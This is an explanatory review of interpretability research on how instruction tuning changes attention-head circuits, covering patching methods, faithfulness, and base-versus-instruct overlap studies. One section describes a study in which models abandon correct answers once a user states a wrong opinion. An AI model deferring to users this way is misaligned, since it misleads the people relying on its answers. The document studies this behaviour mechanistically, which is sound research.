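# Does instruction tuning make a language model's internal circuits easier or harder to interpret?

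## Attention heads, circuits and what it means to interpret them

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow requests. Developers first pretrain a network on a very large body of text, only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or just as easily with more questions in the same style. Developers then train the base model on requests paired with good responses, and usually add preference training, which favours responses that people or other models judged better. The result is an instruct model, the kind behind most chatbots.

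Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how language models compute their outputs. A typical explanation is a circuit, a small subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Some of the best-known circuit work is on base models, but the public mostly uses instruct models, so it matters whether instruction tuning changes how easy circuits are to find and understand. Most direct comparisons use open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, so claims about larger models need separate evidence.

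A base model and its instruction-tuned version can be compared head by head because tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them without changing the number of layers or the number of attention heads in each layer. Head 5 of layer 20 in the base model therefore corresponds to head 5 of layer 20 in the tuned model. Two models pretrained separately have no such correspondence.

Much of the learned structure also survives tuning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) ranks the heads that retrieve opinions and answers in Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning. The two versions share seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that when an experimenter removes some components, others partly compensate, and that this already happens in the base model. The shared layout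 doesn't guarantee any of this, though, so researchers have to measure how much a pair of models shares for each behaviour. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which tuning adjusted attention heads to capture relationships relevant to the instruction, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes heads that hardly mattered in a base model but became critical after further training on mathematics alone.

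### What one attention head does

All these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token of the prompt, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, and each of these takes the stream as its input and adds its own output back. Only the heads move information from one token to another. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, one head computes

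$$\mathbf{h} = \left[\mathbf{A}\,(\mathbf{x}W_V)\right]W_O, \qquad \mathbf{A} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(\mathbf{x}W_Q)(\mathbf{x}W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + \mathbf{M}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds the stream's vectors for all tokens, $d$ is the width of the head, and $\mathbf{M}$ blocks attention to later tokens. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves from those tokens.

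The right continuation of the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", which a model has to copy from the context. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a base model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this. One of the most important heads is 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), which they class as a name mover head.

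The head multiplies the stream's vector at the final token, "to", by $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vectors at that token and every earlier one by $W_K$ to get keys. The better a token's key matches the query, the higher its attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. Name mover heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. The head then multiplies the vector at "Mary" by $W_V$ and $W_O$, scales the result by the attention weight on "Mary" and adds it to the stream at "to". After the last layer, the model converts the stream at "to" into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The vector that the name mover head added raises the logit of "Mary".

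Wang and colleagues tested whether the name mover heads copy names or respond to something else that correlates with the right answer. They ran the vectors for many different names through each head's value and output matrices alone. For all three name movers, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In other models, researchers use the term "retrieval head" for a head that finds relevant information in the prompt and helps carry it into the answer. They identify these heads with various scoring rules, which do not always select the same ones.

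### How heads make up a circuit

Earlier heads determine whether a name mover copies "Mary" or "John" here, by adding information to its query that its own weights don't contain. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, supply the same signal. At the final token, four heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use this signal to write a vector that lowers the name movers' attention to "John", so they copy "Mary" instead.

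In a circuit diagram, the heads are nodes. An edge connects one component's output to another's input, such as an S-inhibition head's output to a name mover's query. Because every component adds to the same stream, each has a possible edge to everything downstream of it. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of those heads make the right answer less likely, and eight are backups that take over the copying when the regular name movers are removed.

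### Testing what a component contributes

To tell which nodes and edges belong to a circuit, researchers change something inside the model and observe how the output changes. They usually measure the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores of two candidate answers. For GPT-2 small on prompts like the one above, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one averages 3.56. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change this difference, which makes it a suitable measure of which name the model favors. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give another reason to prefer it to probabilities. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

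The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, since later parts of the network may rely on a typical nonzero value, so they used averages over similar sentences with unrelated names. Either kind of ablation can understate a component's role if other components compensate.

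Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, saves an activation from one run and inserts it into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between them locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, but not those that deal with English grammar. Inserting activations from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse shows which are necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting only one has no effect, so only patching from clean to corrupted reveals them.

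The method applies to instruct models without modification. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) audits seven of them, and one of its tasks again requires the model to read the answer from the context. The prompt contains a sentence giving an object's colour, a question about that colour, and four options labelled A to D. A second prompt lists the same options with the correct one under another letter. The experimenters copy the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the final token from the second prompt's run into the first. They count a success if the model then prefers the letter that is correct in the second prompt.

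Patching 32,491 edges one at a time is slow, and larger models have far more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, Hanna and colleagues write the estimate as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ measures how sensitive the loss $L$ (here the task score with its sign reversed) is to $v$'s input. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover every edge. The estimate fails where the gradient happens to be flat at the clean prompt, even though a full swap would change the output a great deal. Their improved version therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts; five are enough in practice.

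Once a candidate circuit exists, someone has to check that it does the job. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces on its own:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

The full model scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones. The circuit's score $m$ comes from a run on the clean prompts in which every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted activations. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. (The value can pass 1 if the circuit omits heads that work against the answer.)

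Wang and colleagues use the same word for the gap between model and circuit, so a smaller value is better. The model's logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 3.10, a gap of 0.46. If $b'$ is about zero, as it should be when the corruption makes both names equally likely, the formula gives 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. The comparison is approximate because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, while Hanna and colleagues use patching.

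### Comparing two lists of heads

Researchers usually compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version by comparing two rankings, such as each model's heads ranked by importance. The common measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If the models' top-ten lists share 8 heads, each list has 2 heads of its own, so there are 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 distinct heads and the overlap is 8/12 = 0.67. If the lists share 9, there are 11 distinct heads and the overlap is 9/11 = 0.82.

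The overlap score moves in large steps for lists this short. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, decided in advance to count scores above 0.6 as high and below 0.3 as low. Two top-ten lists that share seven heads score 7/13 = 0.54, and an eighth shared head would lift them into the high band. Chance explains very little of such scores, though, because two random top-ten lists in their models would seldom share more than one head.

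Jaccard overlap also ignores strength. If a head's effect doubles and the head stays on the list, the overlap doesn't change. A moderate overlap also doesn't show whether one circuit could perform another's task. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming the country of a capital with its circuit for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems). The node overlap was 0.58, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories.

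### Five things "more interpretable" can mean

People who claim that tuning makes circuits easier or harder to interpret may have quite different things in mind.

1. Fewer components carry the behaviour. If three heads account for most of the logit difference in one model and thirty do in another, the first is easier to take in.
2. Methods recover the behaviour with a smaller circuit. This depends on the search as much as on the model. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching gave Hanna and colleagues completely unfaithful circuits until they allowed 1,000 edges. The version with averaged gradients avoided the failure, on the same model and the same task.
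3. Components have stable roles that someone can name. "Name mover" is a good label because those heads copy nearly any name they attend to. The eight backups are untidier: four closely resemble name movers, and one attends mostly to the wrong name and copies that.
4. Detectors agree. A detector is a scoring rule that ranks heads by how strongly they seem to perform a function. One may go by attention and another by effect on the output. For the name movers these two kinds of evidence line up, with a correlation above 0.81 between attention to a name and the score the head writes for it.
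5. Findings carry over to related models and prompts. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats "Mary", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%, and the S-inhibition heads attended in a way their account did not cover.

Carry-over is a particular worry with instruct models because they normally receive prompts inside a chat template, the special tokens and role labels that mark who is speaking. An experimenter can leave the template out, as Pandere and colleagues did, to give the base and instruct models identical input, but the instruct model then runs in a format its users rarely use.

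A circuit can change a good deal without becoming harder to interpret on most of these counts. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest early heads of the instruct model have more than twice the average effect that the same heads have in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). If anything, this makes those heads easier to spot. Pandere and colleagues call this pattern gating, where the same heads stay important at a different strength, and contrast it with rewiring, where a largely different set becomes important. Even after rewiring, if the new set is as small as the old one and its roles are as clear, a researcher who starts from the instruct model has no more work than before. However, a description of the base model's circuit no longer applies to the instruct model.

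A circuit can also do well on some of the five and badly on others. Wang and colleagues built a reduced circuit without the backup and opposing heads. It had fewer components than their full circuit and a smaller gap to the model (0.1 against 0.46), so it looks better on size and faithfulness. But it predicts much less well what happens when whole classes of heads are knocked out, because it lacks the heads that take over. Hanna and colleagues found the reverse with their category circuit, which did worse on size because it was much larger than the others, but was moderately faithful on several tasks it was never selected for. Tuning could likewise improve a model on some of the five and worsen it on others, for example by concentrating a behaviour in a few strong heads that each do two jobs instead of one.

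Instruction tuning could affect circuits in three ways. It could preserve them, so that the same heads perform the same functions at a different strength. It could clarify them, by giving a behaviour fewer or more sharply defined components. Or it could obscure them, so that the usual methods need larger circuits to recover a behaviour or no longer identify the same heads as important.

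## The case that tuning keeps the same heads and changes their strength

The view that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits goes back to *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which compared Llama-7B, a base model from 2023, with three fine-tuned versions. Only Vicuna-7B is an instruct model, trained on chatbot conversations that users had shared online. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned only on arithmetic, using the same synthetic data. Goat's developers used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, while Prakash and colleagues made FLoat by training all the weights. Nearly all the paper's evidence about changes in strength comes from these two arithmetic models rather than Vicuna.

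### One circuit in four models

The task was entity tracking, which here means tracking which object is in which box. Each prompt puts seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on) and ends with a query such as "Box F contains the". Over 500 prompts, Llama-7B gave the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Training on conversations barely changed the accuracy (67% for Vicuna), while training on arithmetic raised it to 82% for both Goat and FLoat, even though that training didn't target entity tracking.

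To find Llama-7B's circuit, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another and leaves the component's other effects alone. The replacement comes from a run on a prompt with a random query and random labels and objects. If the patch changes the probability of the right object from $p_{\text{org}}$ to $p_{\text{patch}}$, the path scores

$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}},$$

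and the most negative scores mark the most important paths. Prakash and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that feed those, and so worked back to four groups. They started with 90 heads and dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72 (a head that acts in two groups counts twice).

The circuit starts at the first appearance of the queried box's label, where five heads called structure readers collect information about that part of the prompt. At the label in the query, 20 position detectors use this information to compute the right object's position in the list. Seven position transmitters move that position to the final token, where 40 value fetchers use it to attend to the object and copy the object into the answer.

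The claim that the middle groups carry a position, not the object itself, comes from patching between prompts for which the two hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose the original prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross, and asks about the first box. A second prompt lists a book, a cup and a computer in boxes with other labels, and asks about the third. Copying a group's output from the second run into the first should produce "computer" if the group carries the object, or "cross", the third object in the original list, if it carries a position. By this kind of test, 14 of the 20 position detectors and five of the seven transmitters encode position, and all 40 value fetchers encode the object. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what the structure readers encode, and named them after their attention patterns.

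They then kept the same 72 heads in each tuned model, replaced the output of all the other heads with an average, and left the feed-forward blocks unchanged. They define faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy of Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
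| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size almost never gave a right answer, so size alone does not explain these scores. The description of the base model's circuit applies to Vicuna almost unchanged. But Vicuna tracks objects no better than Llama-7B, so there is no improvement for stronger heads to explain, and Prakash and colleagues did not search for Vicuna's own circuit. The Vicuna result therefore supports the claim that tuning keeps the same heads, but it is little evidence on whether tuning changes their strength.

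In Goat and FLoat, by contrast, Llama's 72 heads perform better (0.73 and 0.72) than the whole of Llama-7B does (0.66), so either those heads work better after tuning or the feed-forward blocks give them better input. The 72 heads still perform well below the full tuned models. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each, including 54 of Llama's 72, and concluded that fine-tuning had added components.

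Two things weaken that conclusion. First, path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep, and the search began with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for each arithmetic model, so some of the difference in circuit size was there from the start. Second, Goat's 175-head circuit also works in Llama-7B, where it scores 0.77, well above both the full base model and the 72-head circuit, so at least some of the "added" heads could evidently help with the task before tuning. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the full base model does worse because it contains heads that work against the right answer.

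### Patching activations from one model into another

To find out which step of the circuit had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts, whereas the cross-model version uses one prompt and two models:

1. Run Goat on an entity-tracking prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads from Goat's circuit, such as the value fetchers.
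2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of Llama-7B compute the answer, and measure its accuracy over many prompts.
4. Compare the result with Llama-7B's normal 0.66 and Goat's 0.82. An accuracy near 0.82 means that what these heads output in Goat is enough to produce the whole improvement.

They did this for Goat and FLoat but not for Vicuna. Patching the value fetchers brought Llama-7B up to the tuned models' accuracy. Patching the position transmitters also raised its accuracy substantially, though by less. The patching could have failed, because the tuned models might have encoded the same information in directions that Llama-7B doesn't use.

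The experiment shows that the improvement passes through these heads, but not that the heads themselves became stronger. The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in the earlier groups, and the gain from the transmitters suggests that some of the improvement arises there. The patched heads were the 56 value fetchers in Goat's circuit that encode the object. Some of these are not in Llama's circuit, so the result doesn't distinguish the effect of stronger shared heads from that of additional heads. Prakash and colleagues speculate that both contribute.

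Another difficulty is that hybrid runs can behave like neither model. *Represented but misread* (2026) patches whole residual-stream states between base models and versions trained on example responses. In one case, states from the tuned model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, well below the tuned model's own score of −0.04. Prakash and colleagues found no such overshoot with the value fetchers, which makes their result easier to trust.

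Would the same experiment come out the same way for an instruct model? Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, gives some reason to doubt it. Zhou splits each model at a fixed depth, usually about 60% of the way up, and combines the lower layers of either model with the upper layers of the other. The test takes place at the first token where the base and tuned models disagree, and the score is the logit of the tuned model's token minus that of the base model's. Swapping in the tuned upper layers raises this score by $\Delta_B$ if the lower layers come from the base model, and by $\Delta_D$ if they come from the tuned one. The difference,

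$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B,$$

measures how much the upper layers depend on changes that tuning made lower down.

In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the upper layers worked just as well without the rest of the tuning. Their gain on mathematical prompts was 3.43 with the base model's lower layers and 3.28 with OpenMath2's own. Across five pairs of base and instruct models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the average gain from the instruct model's upper layers was 2.44 with its own lower layers but only 0.76 with the base model's, a drop of roughly two-thirds.

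Zhou tested whole blocks of layers, so both versions could still be using the same heads, and OpenMath2 is a different model from Goat. But the results suggest that late components can improve more or less on their own when the training is mathematical, and that instruction tuning makes late and early changes depend on each other. If so, the simple account that Prakash and colleagues drew from arithmetic, in which tuning improves one identifiable step, may not describe instruct models well.

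### Prompts that contradict a known fact

Pandere and colleagues then directly compared base and instruct models on a behaviour that instruction tuning changes a great deal. They gave models prompts that contradicted facts the models knew, and measured whether they answered from the prompt or from memory. Earlier researchers had attributed the choice to context heads, which promote what the prompt contains, and memory heads, which promote what the weights contain, but *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that highly influential heads often do both.

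The study covers Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B, each paired with its instruct version. Every fact comes in two forms. The terse form states a falsehood once, for example that Russia's capital is Tokyo, then repeats the sentence without its last word. The coherent form builds a passage around the falsehood, citing an official website and a royal palace in Tokyo, and ends with a question. No prompt uses a chat template.

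Pandere and colleagues let each model generate up to ten tokens and counted how often it gave the false answer from the prompt:

| Model pair | Terse, base | Terse, instruct | Coherent, base | Coherent, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

With terse prompts, context-following fell by 41 to 50 percentage points, even though instruction tuning is supposed to make models do what the prompt asks. Pandere and colleagues consider the fall sensible because the prompt makes a false statement and gives no support for it. The models mostly returned to the remembered answer, although some gave neither that answer nor the prompt's (Gemma did so on 48 of 870 prompts after tuning and on none before).

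With coherent passages the fall nearly disappears in Llama and Gemma, though Qwen still drops by 12 points. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to follow bare contradictions, but not well-written ones. This fits earlier findings reviewed in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). A fluent false passage lacks the signs of error that a bare name swap gives, and in one experiment models followed such passages 96% of the time. But Pandere and colleagues' coherent prompts also repeat the false answer three to five times and add a question-and-answer format. Repetition alone could make a model more likely to produce a word, so the comparison doesn't establish that coherence causes the difference.

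### Gating or rewiring?

Pandere and colleagues asked whether this change in behaviour comes from gating (the same heads at a different strength) or rewiring (a largely new set). Under their rule, an overlap above 0.6 between the two models' most important heads counts as gating, below 0.3 counts as rewiring, and anything in between is ambiguous. Edge overlap only refines a gating result, to "strict gating" if it is high or "gating with rewired edges" if it is low. The rule also requires a large change in behaviour, since otherwise there is nothing to explain.

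Each head's score measures how much a small change in its output would move the model between the false answer and the remembered one. The summary measure of head overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, so all three count as gating. Path patching on the top twenty heads ranked them much as the scores did in all six models, although none of the six correlations was significant on its own. The heads stayed in the upper half of the network, and their median layer shifted by at most two.

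To see whether heads changed roles, Pandere and colleagues gave each an index

$$S = \frac{\text{pull towards context} - \text{pull towards memory}}{|\text{pull towards context}| + |\text{pull towards memory}|},$$

which is +1 for a pure context head and −1 for a pure memory head. Only two or three heads per family switched sides after tuning. Ablating the selected heads also changed context-following in the predicted direction, in base and instruct models alike.

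Pandere and colleagues also compared the 50 highest-ranked edges in each model, out of 87,000 to 390,000. The overlap was 0.61 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.54 for Gemma. Llama therefore qualifies as strict gating, and the other two as gating with an ambiguous edge result. They relate the lower edge overlap in Qwen and Gemma to earlier work on arithmetic by Xu Wang and colleagues, in which fine-tuning kept the important nodes but changed the edges between them.

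### How firm the verdicts are

The case against rewiring is solid. In every top-ten list in the paper, the base and instruct models share at least seven heads, and rewiring would require four or fewer. Whether the overlap is always "high" is less certain, especially for Qwen. Its overlap of 0.60 matches the average of the scores for context heads (0.67) and memory heads (0.54), and one fewer shared head in either list would have put that average below the threshold for "high". Ranking all of Qwen's heads together on terse prompts gives an overlap of 0.82 for the top ten but only 0.54 for the top twenty. On coherent prompts, the top ten are identical.

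The edge verdicts depend even more on where the list stops:

| Number of top edges compared | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 50 (chosen in advance) | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

All three families would count as strict gating with a cut-off of ten edges, and none would with 1,000. (Pandere and colleagues describe the values at 1,000 as "low", but all are above 0.3, which makes them ambiguous under the paper's own rule.) At the chosen cut-off of 50, Llama's label depends on a single edge, since the two versions share 38 of their top 50 and the overlap would fall to 0.59 if they shared 37. Fixing the cut-off in advance prevented Pandere and colleagues from picking a convenient one afterwards, but it doesn't show that 50 is the right number. Llama and Qwen may differ in how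 much of their wiring tuning preserved, but their different labels are weak evidence of this.

The rule also gives odd results when circuits differ in size. Llama-7B's entity-tracking circuit and Goat's share 54 of their 193 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.28. Pandere and colleagues' rule would count that as rewiring, yet Prakash and colleagues cite the same two circuits as evidence that fine-tuning preserves mechanisms. Even if Goat's 175 heads had included all 72 of Llama's, the overlap would have been only 0.41. Pandere and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing lists of equal length, but that means they can't detect whether a circuit has grown.

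The prompts are also narrow, and all the facts come from one dataset. The method requires single-token answers, which excluded all 703 facts whose answer is a person's name. Of the 764 facts that remained for Llama and Qwen, 70% concern which sport an athlete plays, and only 20 are about capitals. The edge results cover only terse prompts, because the edge method could not align the coherent ones. The models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

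### Does a change in strength explain the change in behaviour?

Gating means that the same heads matter after tuning and that a change in their strength alters the behaviour. Pandere and colleagues have good evidence for the first part but largely infer the second. The index $S$ can't settle the second part because it is a ratio, so it would stay the same if tuning doubled both a head's pull towards context and its pull towards memory. $S$ does change when the balance between the two shifts, but the average change was tiny (−0.009 for Llama, +0.003 for Qwen and −0.046 for Gemma). Pandere and colleagues describe this as a light reweighting towards memory, but Qwen shifted slightly towards context, and its context-following still fell by more than 40 points.

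Head overlap doesn't track how much tuning changes behaviour either. The top-ten overlap is between 0.67 and 0.82 on terse prompts, where tuning changes the answers dramatically, and between 0.67 and 1.00 on coherent prompts, where it changes them much less. The change in behaviour could come from a different strength in the shared heads, but it could also come from the feed-forward blocks, heads below the top ten, or earlier layers that change what the late heads receive. Zhou's results make the last of these quite plausible.

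Cross-model activation patching could help decide whether the context and memory heads are responsible for the change. Because both versions receive identical tokens, one could copy these heads' outputs from the instruct model into the base model. If context-following in Llama then fell from 0.675 towards 0.263, the heads would be responsible. If it hardly moved, something else would have to explain the change. Pandere and colleagues leave cross-model patching to future work.

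*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gives better evidence of a change in strength. It measures each head's effect separately in Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version. Tuning more than doubles the effect of the early heads that carry a user's stated opinion, but barely changes the effect of the late heads, which retrieve the answer in the next step. The ten strongest late heads have almost the same average effect in the two versions (0.117 and 0.118). The slope of the instruct model's effects against the base model's is 1.01 across all late heads, compared with 1.33 for early heads.

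Some of the doubling may come from how the heads were chosen. Picking the ten strongest heads in the instruct model and then looking up the same heads in the base model favors the instruct model, because heads that scored high partly by luck are more likely to make the list. This effect is probably not large, since the same kind of comparison shows no rise in the late heads. The prompt format is harder to rule out as a cause, because the instruct model received its prompts in a chat template and the base model received plain text. The late heads didn't respond to that difference, but a template that marks the user's turn might well affect the early heads more, since they read what the user has just asserted.

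### Whether tools built on base models carry over

If the circuit survives tuning, researchers could study a base model and apply what they learn to the instruct model that people use. Pandere and colleagues infer that steering methods, pruning methods and probes developed on base models should transfer to their instruct versions, but they didn't test whether any of these tools do.

If the gating picture is right, a method that intervenes on particular heads would not have to find them again after tuning, but it might have to recalibrate the strength of the intervention. For example, if the opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B really have twice the effect after tuning, a setting calibrated on the base model could be badly off in the instruct model.

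Other work offers partial support. Llama's circuit scored 0.97 in Vicuna, so the circuit description transferred successfully, but for one task that tuning barely affected. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) tests base and instruct circuits on each other directly. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) has the closest result on conflicts between prompt and memory. It identifies a single direction in one layer that controls whether a model answers from the context or from prior knowledge. The direction comes from a model fine-tuned for that purpose, but it also works in the instruct and base models of the same family.

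That transfer runs from a tuned model back to its base, the opposite of what Pandere and colleagues propose. When a base model performs a task badly, its mechanism is hard to study. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned version that does the task well can provide insight into how the base model attempts it.

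## The case that tuning makes circuits easier to read

Even if the same heads stay important after tuning, they may become easier to find and understand. Tuning may strengthen the signals a task depends on, so that the heads carrying them stand out. Tuning also lets a researcher pose a task in one sentence, whereas a base model often needs worked examples, which add computation. Heads may also have more distinct functions after tuning, which would make them easier to label.

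An early version of this argument comes from Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*. They compared explanations of models before and after instruction tuning. They concluded that tuning helps a model recognise which part of a prompt is the instruction, and leads attention heads to capture more word relations involving instruction verbs. That should make it easier to tell which heads respond to an instruction. But a head could capture more relations involving "translate" without having more effect on the translation, so experiments that intervene on heads are better evidence.

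### Heads whose output names the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) describes what may be the most readable heads in any instruct model. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which scores every token in the vocabulary against the vector a head adds to the residual stream, much as the model does after its last layer. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", the top tokens for head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are variants of "cities". When the prompt asks which company makes a product, the same head's top tokens are variants of "companies". Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads because their output describes the task, not the answer.

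A head counts as a lexical task head on one prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a list of words that describe the task. It counts as one for a whole style of prompt if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style, which is a low threshold.

The heads do affect the answer, though. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts that make the task clear, scaled the averages, and inserted them into prompts that don't mention a task, such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

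The same experiments support the idea that a stronger task signal makes the rest of the circuit work more cleanly. Prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly activate more lexical task heads than prompts it gets wrong, and those heads have larger outputs. When Yang and colleagues scaled up the heads' outputs on failed prompts, some of the answers became correct. More of the heads further along in the circuit then produced the right answer ("Tokyo"), and each contributed more to its logit. (Yang and colleagues call these later heads retrieval heads, although the answer comes from the model's memory and not from the prompt.)

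Does instruction tuning produce lexical task heads? Yang and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The base models have these heads too, though fewer of them for most of the 17 tasks. The locations largely overlap between the two versions, and activating the heads has comparable effects. (The paper plots these comparisons task by task and doesn't give an average count or overlap.)

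Having more of these heads may not make a circuit easier to interpret. More heads have a role that someone can name, but the circuit also has more parts. Some of the increase may come from the fixed cut-off, since a head that matches the word list on 9% of prompts before tuning and 11% afterwards counts as a new one. Some heads may also have already carried the task in the base model, but in a form that the logit lens doesn't turn into words. Tuning would then have made these heads more readable without changing what they do.

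The comparable effects limit the claim further. If the base model's smaller set of heads can repair failed prompts about as well as the instruct model's larger set, the mechanism was largely in place before tuning, and the additional heads may be redundant. However, the repair experiment multiplies the heads' outputs by a scaling factor in both models. It therefore measures what the heads can do when amplified, and doesn't show whether tuning made their normal signal stronger.

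Yang and colleagues also provide some evidence on posing tasks without examples, by showing that examples can fit more than one task. One of their prompts gives the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" and then asks about the Bluesmobile. The intended task is to name the producer, but the second pair also fits naming the country, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Such prompts activated the heads for the producer task less and the heads for the country task more. In another task, the model had to pick the even number from a list. It succeeded 94% of the time with clear examples, but never when the even number in every example also came first in the list.

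An explicit instruction would avoid this kind of ambiguity, so a researcher tracing the circuit would not find two tasks mixed together. But carefully chosen examples also avoid it. For simple facts, a base model doesn't need examples, because it can just continue a prompt like "The capital city of Japan is". Whether the prompt uses instructions or examples has only a moderate effect on which of these lexical task heads a researcher finds. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of prompt share 73% of the heads on average.

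### Opinion heads before and after tuning

The best evidence for the claim that tuning strengthens signals is again the comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. The study uses four-choice science questions that the model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong once the user states a wrong answer. Each question comes in a plain version, a deceptive version that includes the user's wrong opinion, and a label-swapped version. The label-swapped version contains no opinion but moves the correct answer to another letter, so the model should also change its output.

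The researchers patched activations from the plain run into each of the other two. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the answer the model gives in the altered run. The effect of a patch is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original answer.

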